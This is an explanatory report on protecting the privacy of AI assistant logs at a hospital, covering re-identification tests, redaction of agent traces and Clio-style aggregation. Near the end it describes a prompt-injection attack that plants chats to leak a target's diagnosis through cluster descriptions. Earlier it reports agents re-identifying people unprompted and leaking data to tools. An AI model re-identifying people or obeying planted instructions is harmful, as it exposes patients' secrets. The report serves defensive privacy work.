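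Lermen and colleagues cite research on medical records and chatbot conversations from which commercial tools had removed the identifiers. The research found that an attacker with some outside information could still infer sensitive attributes. For example, a person's routine social activities can suggest their age or past drug use.

### Whether laboratory attacks exaggerate the risk

A hospital manager might object that real attackers rarely have such good data, or any reason to go to the trouble. The point about data has some force, because scientists publish papers that match what they say in interviews, while few patients publish details of their appointments. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they may already have been careless about anonymity. Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates may be too high for ordinary users, though they expect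 the rate of wrong guesses to be similar. Ko and colleagues say their cases show that such linkage can occur, but cannot establish how often it does.

Outside data can also be nearly useless for re-identifying people. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* examined insurance claims from 113,000 patients after the researchers had made many of the details less exact. In one simulated attack, an attacker could correctly re-identify 0.84% of the patients, or about 950 people. Matching the same data against the California voter list would identify an expected 0.0005%, or less than one person. However, a claims table is easier to protect than a conversation, because software can change every age in a column to a range but can't do the same for a story someone tells.

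Attackers also make many more mistakes when most of the people they look for aren't on their list. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of guesses that are correct:

share correct = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of targets who are on the list. Of those targets, the attack identifies a share t correctly and matches a share w to the wrong person. It also makes a guess for a share f of the targets who are not on the list. Suppose t is 50%, w is 3% and f is 2%. If every target is on the list, 94% of the guesses are correct. If only 1 target in 100 is on it, about 20% are correct, and a blackmailer would mostly write to the wrong people.

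An attacker can reduce these mistakes by guessing only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only 1 target in 10,000 is on the list, their attack would find 9% of those who are, and 9 in 10 of its guesses would be correct. This requires f to be about one in a million. The estimate is much less certain than it looks, because they measured f on only 5,000 people who were not on the list. Even if the attack made no guess about any of them, the true value of f could be as high as 1 in 1,700.

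The manager's argument fails for hospital staff, who have the best data outside the log for identifying patients. If the log keeps appointment dates, a receptionist who reads that someone's neurology visit moved from 19 March to 5 March can look up the patient in a minute.

The point about motive is also weak, because the blackmailer in the Vastaamo case had one, and at 50 cents an attempt an attacker doesn't need a strong one. People may also re-identify someone by accident. Ko and colleagues gave AI agents two small tables, one without names, that had one person in common. They then asked an ordinary business question that required both tables. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of these tests and GPT-5 in 13%, although nobody had asked them to. Instructing the agents to protect privacy reduced the rates to 7% and zero, but the agents completed the task slightly less often.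 An analyst at the hospital could accidentally re-identify someone in the same way by giving an agent the de-identified log and the appointment calendar.

The evidence suggests that a remote thief would find it hard to trace most patients from their de-identified conversations, but easy to trace a few who have long histories or a public trail. The hospital can't determine from published rates how many such patients it has, so it should run its own test.

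### A test the hospital can run

The test has six steps:

1. Choose the attacker. The hospital should test at least two: a receptionist who is curious about one neighbour, and a thief who wants as many names as possible. *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, a study of speech recordings, calls the thief's approach a "marketer attack" and treats it as the accepted baseline.
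2. Fix the outside data. The receptionist has the appointment system, and the thief has the open web and perhaps a stolen address list. The hospital should write down how many candidates each list contains.
3. Sample patients at random and give the attacker everything stored under each patient's token. A separate sample of people with rare illnesses or unusual jobs shows whether a low average hides a few patients at high risk.
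4. Run the attack with the best AI model that the attacker could plausibly use, and let it decline to answer. The model must run under the same protection as the log. Web searches need particular care, because a query about a bus driver with epilepsy in Millbrook gives her secret to the search company.
5. Confirm each guess against the table that links tokens to patients. The hospital has this table, so it can count both right and wrong guesses exactly, which Li could not do.
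6. Report an upper confidence bound as well as the rate.

The last step matters because a small test often finds nothing. If the attacker identifies none of 300 patients, the upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate is still about 1%, because with no matches the bound is about 3 divided by the sample size. If the true rate were the 0.34% that Jiang and colleagues calculated, more than a third of tests on 300 patients would identify no one. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would have to test about 3,000 patients and find no matches. If it finds 2 matches among 400 patients, the measured rate is 0.5% and the upper bound is about 1.6%.

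The hospital also has to define a match before it starts. Requiring a single correct name may be too lenient, since a thief who narrows a record to three people can phone all of them. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of medical AI agents that consult outside models, uses a stricter definition. A language model reads the messages from one emergency visit and extracts details such as age, vital signs and the patient's complaint. The researchers then search a register of 205,504 patients and count the patient as re-identified if ten or fewer people fit those details. The limit comes from a US rule against publishing any count of fewer than 11 patients. Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a similar threshold, a risk of 0.09, or about 1 in 11.

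Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, give the shortlist a formal guarantee. They first run the attack on texts whose subjects they know, and record how far down the attacker's ranking they have to go to include the right person in, say, 95% of cases. They then apply the same cut-off to new texts to get a shortlist for each. These shortlists contain the right person at least 95% of the time, provided the new texts resemble the earlier ones and the right person is among the candidates.

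In their results on 1,268 court cases, the risk depended strongly on what the attacker knew. The table gives the median length of the shortlist and the share of cases in which the attacker's first guess was right.

| What the attacker knows about each case | First guess right, standard release | Shortlist, standard release | First guess right, quasi-identifiers masked | Shortlist, quasi-identifiers masked |
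|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the case | 5.2% | 1,268 | 0.3% | 1,268 |
| Keywords from the case | 97.3% | 1 | 87.2% | 4 |
| Text about the case | 99.4% | 1 | 96.4% | 1 |

The same documents look safe against an attacker who knows only the basic facts but are almost fully exposed to one who has keywords. Testing only against the weaker attacker would therefore have falsely reassured the court.

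A long shortlist can also make text look safer than it is. For the keyword attacker and the masked documents, the typical shortlist has 19 names at 99% confidence, 4 at 95% and 1 at 90%. Requiring higher confidence lengthens the list because it has to cover the hardest cases. A hospital that releases text whenever the shortlist has at least 11 names would approve these documents at 99% confidence, although the attacker's first guess is right 87% of the time. The hospital should therefore report the share of correct first guesses beside the length of the shortlist.

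The result applies only to the attacker and the kind of text in the test. When Huang and colleagues calibrated the method on profiles made from ten blog posts and then applied it to profiles made from one post, the shortlists contained the right author 83.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The hospital should repeat its test when it changes its de-identification software or when much stronger AI models appear.

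If too many patients can be traced, the hospital can make their details less exact, for example by changing "58-year-old school bus driver in Millbrook" to "professional driver in her fifties". If the surrounding county has 50,000 people, 1 in 100 of them drives for a living and 1 driver in 7 is in their fifties, about 70 people fit the new description, or fewer if most of the drivers are men. An investigator can still see why the assistant told Marta to stop driving. But if 1 person in 100 has epilepsy, the expected number of these drivers who have it is below one again, so the change protects her only from people who don't know about her illness.

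### When European law treats text as anonymous

Under the GDPR, whether text is anonymous depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, including means available to people other than the data holder. The cost and time required also count, so measurements like Li's are relevant to the law. An attack that once took an investigator days and now takes four minutes is more likely to be used, and the same text can therefore cease to be anonymous. Companies have long treated removing names as a way to lower their legal risk, but according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn’t a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026), advances in AI are making that assumption hard to sustain.

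The EU Court of Justice considered whose means of identifying a person count in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in 2017. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the table linking codes to names. Several people complained that the agency had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed, and the agency went to court.

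The Court held that a personal opinion is information about the person who expresses it. It also held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it, so the comments were personal data for Deloitte only if Deloitte could reasonably identify the people who wrote them. But the agency could identify them, and when it collected the comments it had a duty to tell them who would receive their data. It therefore had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

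Under the GDPR, a de-identified log remains personal data for a hospital while it can trace entries through its own records, even if it destroys the table linking tokens to patients. To help judge whether a copy would be anonymous for a university, the hospital can run the test with only the data and tools the university could obtain. Whatever the result, the hospital's privacy notice should tell patients that universities may receive their conversations.

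In the United States, the Safe Harbor checklist does not depend on how easy an attack has become. But under Expert Determination, the level of de-identification depends on the context and the risk, according to *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018). The same test could therefore support an expert's opinion. In either legal system, a favourable result covers only the attacks that were practical on the day of the test. The university may keep its copy for years after that, so the hospital should set a date by which the university must delete the copy or the hospital must test it again.

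## Redacting agent traces while keeping them useful for diagnosis

After de-identifying the conversations, the hospital still has to redact the agent trace, the record of what its assistant did. Suppose the assistant moves the wrong patient's appointment, and engineers at the start-up that built it have to find out why. They don't need Marta's name, but they do need to know whether the appointment belonged to the patient who had signed in. Removing her name from a trace while preserving that comparison is harder than removing it from a chat.

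### Where a trace holds identifiers

Much of a trace is text that software generates for other software. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 public sessions of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The sessions averaged about 46 tool calls, and the logs include each call's arguments (the values the agent passes to the tool) and result. If an agent opens a file of patient records, the patients' names can end up in the log even though nobody typed them into the session.

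Identifiers may also be in a form that a detector doesn't recognise. Programs often encode text before sending it, and in base64, a common encoding, "marta" becomes "bWFydGE=". Even a count of search results can identify a patient if nobody else has that many.

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) searched 45 real sessions from one developer's coding agent for strings that looked like passwords or access keys. Such strings appeared in 1,326 records, only 44 of which the developer had typed. The rest were the agent's own messages and tool arguments, where it had repeated secrets or passed them into commands. A filter on the user's messages alone would have missed 97% of these records. Some of the strings may have been harmless, since only 208 matches were high-confidence.

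Agents also pass on more data than a task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models in invented scenarios and found that they sent sensitive data to outside tools unnecessarily in 62 to 86% of cases. Sensitive data reached the system logs even more often, because the logs included the agents' reasoning. Pattern-matching rules found only 8% of the leaks in a labelled test set, since agents mostly paraphrased what they disclosed. The models date from 2024, so current rates may differ.

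A trace can reveal personal details even after its identifiers are removed. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to infer 17 attributes, such as religion and citizenship, for 1,000 invented users. The main model got 18.0% right by guessing, 26.3% from the tool calls of one task and 32.8% from those of four linked tasks. Most of the information was in the arguments and results of the calls, and inferences from the tools' names and order alone were no better than guessing. The models almost never recovered an exact identifier, getting 35 right out of 16,000. Software wrote the tasks from the users' profiles, which may have made the attributes easier to infer than those of real users.

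### The cost of removing too much

The simplest way to protect people is to replace every value in the trace with a placeholder. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) measured how this affects diagnosis. In its traces, an agent picks the wrong record at an early step and later tools work correctly on that record, so the failure appears only at the end. Given the full trace, five AI models found the faulty step in 34 to 97% of cases. After redaction they found it in at most 0.5%, although they could still tell that most runs had failed. On 218 public traces of naturally occurring failures, the success rate fell from 10–24% to zero.

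Selective redaction can be much less disruptive. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype that masked only the fields that the receiving agent did not need. Leaks through shared memory and messages between agents fell from 31.5% to 2.4% of cases, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The hospital could similarly keep the assistant from reading a patient's medication list when it only has to move an appointment, so that Marta's antidepressant would never enter the trace.

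### Measuring repair and disclosure on the same runs

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from November, tested which details a trace has to keep. It uses three workflows with invented customers: one converts a file of records to another format, one reconciles customers' totals in a database, and one adds up transactions for a report. The final test had 240 executions, 30 without a fault and 210 with a deliberate one, such as an incomplete scan, a changed amount or records from the wrong customer. Xu and colleagues exported every trace under 15 policies, which ranged from keeping the raw trace to keeping only metadata.

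For each export, a rule-based diagnostic program looked for the fault and could propose a small change to the workflow's settings. A trusted program then applied the change to a copy of the original data, reran the workflow and checked the output. This test is stricter than scoring the diagnosis alone, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad repair. A simulated attacker searched the same export to identify which of 32 customers the request concerned.

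In one case, someone requested customer A's 64 records, but a faulty filter selected 16 of customer B's. The raw trace shows the mismatch. Pattern redaction, which replaces text shaped like an email address or account key with a placeholder, hid both customers' identifiers, so the diagnostic program couldn't check whether they matched. The program made no change, and the output still contained B's records.

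Two other exports preserved the comparison without the names. The first adds comparison facts, which are the results of checks the exporter ran on the original data. In this case, it reported that none of the rows belonged to the requested customer. The second uses execution-scoped pseudonyms, tokens that stay the same within one execution and change in the next. The request and the rows had different tokens, so the program reading the export could detect the mismatch by comparing them. With either export, that program instructed the workflow to select the requested customer, and the trusted program looked up who that was. The new output contained A's 64 records.

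Pattern redaction also failed to hide A, whose encoded email address remained in a notification. The attacker decoded the address and found A in the customer list.

The table gives results for eight of the policies. "Field removal" deletes the columns that hold owners' details, notes and raw file contents. Scrubadub is a general de-identification tool like Presidio, and both ran with default settings.

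| Export | Correct output, of 210 faulty runs | Customer uniquely identified, of 240 runs | Customer's full identifier exposed, of 240 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Field removal | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Scrubadub | 210 | 153 | 240 |
| Presidio | 184 | 202 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution-scoped pseudonyms | 210 | 0 | 0 |

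Twenty of the faults did not damage the output, so a program that changed nothing would score 20 in the first column. Pattern redaction lost all 60 faults involving the wrong customer or a mixture of customers, and 10 of the 30 involving changed amounts.

The last column is the better guide to the raw trace, which exposed the customer every time. The raw trace has a lower figure than the redacted ones in the second column because of how the attack is scored. The attacker "uniquely identifies" a customer only if that customer alone has the highest score, and raw traces often contain other customers' identifiers, which produce ties. Pattern redaction removed many of these competing matches and left the requested customer alone at the top. Pattern redaction's figure is higher in the second column than in the last because a fragment of an identifier can be enough to single someone out.

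The strength of the attacker also matters. A simpler matcher identified the customer in 49 of the 240 pattern-redacted traces, while one that also allowed for differences in case and spacing and for addresses written with "at" and "dot" identified the customer in 225. An operator that tested only with the simpler matcher would have thought pattern redaction worked fairly well.

In the benchmark, Presidio left the customer's full identifier in 235 of 240 traces, which should concern anyone who publishes traces. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding-agent sessions, used Presidio to remove names and contact details from prompts and responses, and a second tool to remove credentials.

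Metadata alone detected 115 of the 120 structural faults, such as incomplete scans and wrong settings, but none of the faults involving the wrong customer. This supports the common industry default of logging metadata without content. *LLM logging*, the software company GitLab's guidance for its developers, forbids them to log user inputs and full prompts without explicit permission. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which describes OpenTelemetry's widely used telemetry standard, makes it optional to record the chat history, including tool arguments. The hospital could follow the same default and collect more detail only when it suspects that the assistant has touched the wrong patient's data.

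Xu and colleagues also tested 144 traces in which a small language model chose the tool calls. The diagnostic program detected all 36 faults involving the wrong customer or a mixture of customers with comparison facts, but none with pattern redaction. The attacker could still identify the customer in 113 traces after pattern redaction. After field removal, the attacker could identify the customer in 127 traces from the model's explanations, tool arguments and tool responses alone.

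### A second diagnostic program

The rule-based program and the comparison facts came from the same researchers and used the same categories, so they may have fitted each other unusually well. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote a second program, which searches for the smallest permitted change that would explain everything wrong in the trace and does nothing if two changes are equally good.

The workflow ended with a correct output in all 42 new faulty runs with the raw trace or execution-scoped pseudonyms, in 39 with comparison facts and in 28 with pattern redaction. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most two fewer correct outputs than with the raw trace, so comparison facts narrowly failed with three fewer. In two of those three runs, the export left out the column separator setting, which had caused the fault. In the third, the facts correctly showed that the totals differed,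 so the program treated the amounts as possibly wrong too, found two equally good repairs and chose neither.

Pseudonyms let the recipient make comparisons that the exporter didn't anticipate, which comparison facts don't allow. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, found a similar advantage when they hid private details in the transcripts that agents send to model providers. Four models completed 2.5% of 200 test tasks with generic placeholders, but 89.5 to 100% with consistent substitutes that kept the form of the original, such as its file extension. These tasks test whether an agent can keep working, but an engineer reading a trace needs much of the same structure.

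### Linked traces and row counts

Pseudonyms make it easier to tell that two traces concern the same customer. Xu and colleagues measured this as the chance that an attacker rates a pair of traces about the same customer as more likely to match than a pair about different customers, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pseudonyms that stayed the same across executions scored 1.0 in all three workflows. Pseudonyms that changed with each execution scored 0.88, 0.50 and 0.96, and comparison facts scored 0.88, 0.50 and 0.66. Traces of the same customer also shared input data, which probably explains part of these scores. The hospital's own investigators need a lasting token such as K-7731 to connect Marta's conversations, but the hospital should replace that token in any trace it sends out.

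A different attack worked equally well under all 15 policies. The attacker knew how many rows each customer had, and every export included the number of rows that the customer filter had selected. In 97 of the 240 runs, only the requested customer had that many rows. If Marta is the only patient with exactly 41 neurology appointments, a trace showing 41 search results identifies her to anyone with access to the calendar.

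Removing seven fields from the comparison-fact export, including the counts of rows, bytes and distinct keys, reduced the matches from 97 to zero. The original diagnostic program still produced a correct output in all 210 faulty runs. Xu and colleagues did not test the second program on the reduced export, and it might have needed some of the removed counts.

The figure of 97 doesn't apply to a hospital. Only three of the 32 customers had any rows, whereas many of a hospital's patients will share a small count. But an attacker who knows several counts for each patient can combine them.

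### What the benchmark leaves untested

The customers and faults were artificial, and the diagnostic programs chose from a short list of permitted repairs. The pseudonym software had the format of every identifier in advance, and the attacker searched for the same formats. The zeros in the table therefore show that the software covered those formats, but it could still miss a misspelt surname or a nickname.

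The attacker did not use an AI agent with web access, like the ones that identified scientists from their interviews. That limitation matters more at the hospital, where a tool argument may contain part of a patient's story. If the assistant searches the calendar for "urgent neurology, blackout while driving school bus", replacing Marta's name and record number does not stop her colleagues from recognizing her.

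The benchmark also measures fault diagnosis, not the detection of malice. Comparison facts would help catch a patient who reads other people's records, because the record's owner would differ from the signed-in user. They would not reveal a thief who uses Marta's password to open her record, because the two would match. The hospital would need sign-in metadata to notice the thief, so a trace that is good enough for the start-up's engineers may be useless to an abuse investigator.

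### Before exporting a trace

Xu and colleagues advise exporters to check encoded identifiers, counts and linkage separately, then test repairs with the recipient's program and an independent one. An engineer at the hospital could work in this order:

1. Write down the question that the recipient has to answer. If a tool keeps crashing, metadata is probably enough. If the assistant moved the wrong appointment, the recipient also needs to know whether it belonged to the patient who had signed in.
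2. List the fields that the question requires and delete everything else, including the assistant's explanations and the contents of files. A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also removes fields that nobody thought of. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* describes a ready-made component that does this.
3. Decode the remaining fields and replace each identifier with a comparison fact or an execution-scoped pseudonym. Pseudonyms require a secret key. Honeycomb's *handle sensitive information*, a monitoring company's documentation, warns that an attacker can reverse an ordinary hash, a fixed scrambling of the value, by trying every likely input. A seven-digit record number has only ten million possible values.
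4. Search for passwords and access keys, remove them from the export, and replace any that are still in use.
5. Delete counts and file sizes or change them to ranges, and give dates as intervals. "Moved 14 days earlier" is harder to look up in the appointment calendar than 19 March and 5 March.
6. Attack the export. Search it for the patient's real details in every common encoding, compare any remaining numbers with the hospital's records, and try to link two traces of the same patient. If it still contains free text, run the hospital's re-identification test on it as well.
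7. Insert known faults in a test system that holds no real patients, export the traces in the same way, and check that both diagnostic programs can still repair them. If they can't, add the missing comparison or setting and repeat the attack before sending anything.

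## Reporting patterns across conversations instead of the conversations

Redaction makes a single conversation or trace safer to show someone. Aggregation reports patterns across many conversations instead of showing the conversations themselves. To find out whether patients are halving their tablets to save money, a manager at the hospital needs only a count and a short description. The best-documented system for this is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described the system in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it and attack the copy.

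### From a conversation to a cluster

Clio starts with a large sample of conversations. If the hospital ran it on March's log, Marta's request for an earlier appointment would go through seven steps:

1. Extract facets. A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Ordinary code works out some facets, such as the number of messages, and a language model works out others, such as what the user wanted.
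2. Summarise without private details. The model describes the request in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out names, places, phone numbers and the like. Marta's summary might be "The user asked for an earlier neurology appointment after blackouts on new epilepsy medication."
3. Embed. Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
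4. Cluster. An algorithm called k-means uses these numbers to sort the summaries into groups, often thousands of them.
5. Describe the clusters. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. Marta's cluster might be "Request an earlier specialist appointment because of side effects".
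6. Drop small clusters. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
7. Audit. A model rates each remaining description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (contains no identifying detail), and Clio removes those with private information.

Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with broad subjects and work down. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, the hospital's monthly volume.

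### Measured accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on known subjects. Clio clustered them without subject labels and assigned each cluster to one of 20 broad categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about subjects such as drug manufacture and extremism, its accuracy was 84%. Some of that drop may come from overlapping categories and from Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic examples. Any remaining drop would mean that Clio is less accurate on the conversations that matter most to a safety team.

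These figures cover only what a conversation is about. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the company did not validate clusters that judge the model's behaviour or the user's feelings. Descriptions also tend to assume the worst, partly because Clio's instructions favour naming harmful behaviour clearly. Legal guidance, for example, can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so cluster sizes are a poor measure of how common something is. The hospital could use Clio to discover that the assistant sometimes gives poor advice about tablets, but it would need another method to find out how often.

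To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditing model on a sample of 5,000 real conversations at successive stages of processing. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation, compared with about 1.5% after the summary step. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5 for privacy, a few scored 4 and none scored lower. The auditing model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

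The hospital would start from a worse position, because every one of its conversations contains identifiers. If the summary step missed private information at the same rate as in Anthropic's test, 15% of the hospital's summaries, or 15,000 a month, would still contain it. The audit also measures only whether a description could identify someone, not how sensitive it is, so its instructions give the top privacy score to a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts. That is reasonable for a cluster of a thousand strangers, but not if a reader already knows who is in the cluster.

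### How Anthropic has used Clio since 2024

Clio soon became a regular research tool. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that Anthropic had used it to study work-related use in about a million conversations sampled from one week, and planned to repeat the study every six months. A later Anthropic report used privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with the company's coding agent.

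In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outside researchers use it. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. They received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic's staff first read all the open-ended clusters and edited or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of them, depending on the study. The company then published what the researchers had received.

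The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that the error is hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public chat dataset, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question for this reason. A hospital could reduce the problem by letting its privacy officer compare a few hundred conversations with their categories, but this would expose those patients to one more reader.

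### What clusters reveal to a safety team

Clusters can expose coordinated abuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated operation and removed it. Clio groups text by meaning, so it also caught some operations that varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching phrases.

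Anthropic also used Clio to look for harms it had not foreseen, for example after it released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer. Before that year's US elections, its staff reviewed clusters of political conversations. They acted mostly on ordinary campaign material, which the company's rules prohibited.

A third use is to find errors in existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where the scores and the safety classifiers disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, as well as job applications, possibly because CVs contain many personal details. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. At the hospital, the same comparison might show that the classifier for record snooping keeps flagging parents who ask about their children's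 appointments. Correcting that would spare those families a reviewer's attention.

Clio is much less useful for rare events. One portal account that asks about eleven record numbers would not form its own cluster, so the hospital would still need its weekly count for each account. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact number of clusters secret, because an attacker could use it to estimate how much coordinated traffic would go unnoticed.

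### The way back to accounts

A safety team must know which accounts are in a suspicious cluster before it can stop them. Anthropic's safety runs therefore omit the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and staff can link the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised people can see those results. The safety runs also cover some traffic from customers who build on Anthropic's models, which the research leaves out. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* acknowledges that the safety runs use a different version of the system.

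The claim that Clio shows analysts no private information therefore applies to research and product analysis. The safety version lacks two of the four privacy protections, and the published test on 5,000 conversations does not measure what that version's users can see. It works more like a search tool for a log, directing reviewers to the conversations worth opening. It still helps privacy if reviewers open fewer innocent conversations, but it requires a log that links text to accounts.

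Even the research version starts with the full text of conversations, which it processes in a restricted environment. Anthropic's samples typically cover a week or more, so the company has to keep the conversations at least that long. Aggregation limits who sees the content, but the stored text is still exposed to court orders and theft.

The hospital could store less by summarising each conversation when it ends and deleting the text, since only the later steps need many conversations at once. But it could not then investigate most complaints, and the summaries would still be sensitive. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested Clio's summary instructions on 100 invented medical chats. Claude Haiku 3, a small model that Clio originally used for this step, left the patient's disease in 49% of the summaries and age in 22%.

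### Why a minimum group size can fail

Suppose the hospital publishes descriptions of all clusters with at least 50 conversations, a minimum meant to hide each patient among at least 49 others. An attacker who wants to know about Marta submits 49 conversations similar to the one he thinks she had. If hers joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and the hospital publishes its description. The attacker knows what he wrote, so anything else in the description must come from Marta.

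Comparing two releases can have the same effect without any planted conversations. Suppose the hospital reports that 61 patients asked about driving with epilepsy in March. Marta then objects to the use of her data, and the hospital reissues the report with a total of 60. Both numbers are above the minimum, but anyone who knows that only her data was removed can tell that she asked.

A single release can also reveal a number the operator has suppressed. Anthropic describes a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. The company doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person or group. It also considers comparisons between its studies ineffective, because each uses a different random sample and period. A hospital that counts every conversation lacks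 that protection, since its totals change by exactly the number of patients added or removed.

It also matters whether the minimum counts conversations or people. If it counts only conversations, one patient who writes 50 times about a rare illness is enough to form a publishable cluster. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) points out that a simple conversation minimum does not guarantee any particular number of distinct users. Clio sets a minimum for both conversations and people.

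Mehta planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other distinctive strings in 3,000 invented conversations. When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. With a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and software that removed identifiers by their format, none leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The test was easy for the software because it was already set up to match the format of the planted strings. Mehta did not test the two protections separately, so it is unclear how much the minimum size contributed.

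### Extracting a diagnosis from cluster descriptions

Clio's descriptions don't quote conversations, so an attacker has to get the system to include private details in them. Annamalai and colleagues tried this on a copy of Clio running on their own computers. In each run, they added one invented medical chat to 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom of the person in the invented chat, and had to work out which of 47 diseases that person had.

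The attacker tried to get the target's medical history into the published cluster description by planting 49 chats, one fewer than the minimum cluster size of 50. The planted chats resembled the target's chat closely enough that the clustering step might group them with it. They also contained hidden instructions to the models that write the summaries and descriptions (prompt injection). If the target's chat did not join them, the cluster was normally too small to appear.

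Annamalai and colleagues repeated this for 100 targets with four families of models. The table shows how often a target's chat joined the planted cluster, and how often the attacker identified the target's disease, either by searching the published descriptions for keywords or by giving them to a language model. An attacker who guessed from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time.

| Models running the copy | Target joined the cluster | Disease identified, keyword search | Disease identified, language model |
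|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 89% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 | 46% | 37% | 44% |
| LLaMA 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% |

Some of these successes were lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever the descriptions gave no answer. When the attacker answered only if a description matched the target and named a disease, it answered for 17 of the 100 targets with the Claude version and was right about all of them. With Qwen, it answered for 65 and was right about 98.4% of them. An attacker who knows which answers to trust can use them for blackmail.

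In a test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the auditing model flagged none of the 163 clusters that exposed a target's disease. It gave more than half of them the top score, often because they contained no names or places and the age, gender and illness seemed too common to identify anyone. But this attacker already knew whom the description was about, and Anthropic's own list of privacy harms includes learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person.

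The attack worked less well on larger datasets. With the Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker extracted the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, the hospital's monthly volume. The 2% figure comes from two successes in 100 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The attacker also has to plant a new set of chats for each person.

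### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing it. The company acknowledged the general risk and commented on how feasible the attack would be. It said it was exploring better filters for the summaries and cluster descriptions, and tighter limits on access.

In its August appendix, Anthropic argues that planting conversations is possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an outsider would not know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected at random and pass human review. For the same release, the company gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to look for breaches. They identified no users, but linked one cluster to a well-known open-source project.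 In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues rightly object that the audit did not consider an outside researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who knows a study's design in advance and plants conversations to suit it. Anthropic reviews researchers' questions and tries them on WildChat first, but neither check would detect conversations planted later. Human review is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Annamalai and colleagues made a version of the attack whose descriptions look harmless to a reviewer. With the Claude models, it still extracted the disease for 25 of 100 targets, compared with 26 for the undisguised version.

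Random sampling is the strongest part of Anthropic's defence. If a study samples 1 conversation in 100, it will usually miss the target's conversation, and an attacker cannot change that by planting more conversations. Raising the minimum cluster size would also help. If Clio required 500 conversations per cluster and still based each description on 50 of them, the target's conversation would have only a one-in-ten chance of being among those 50.

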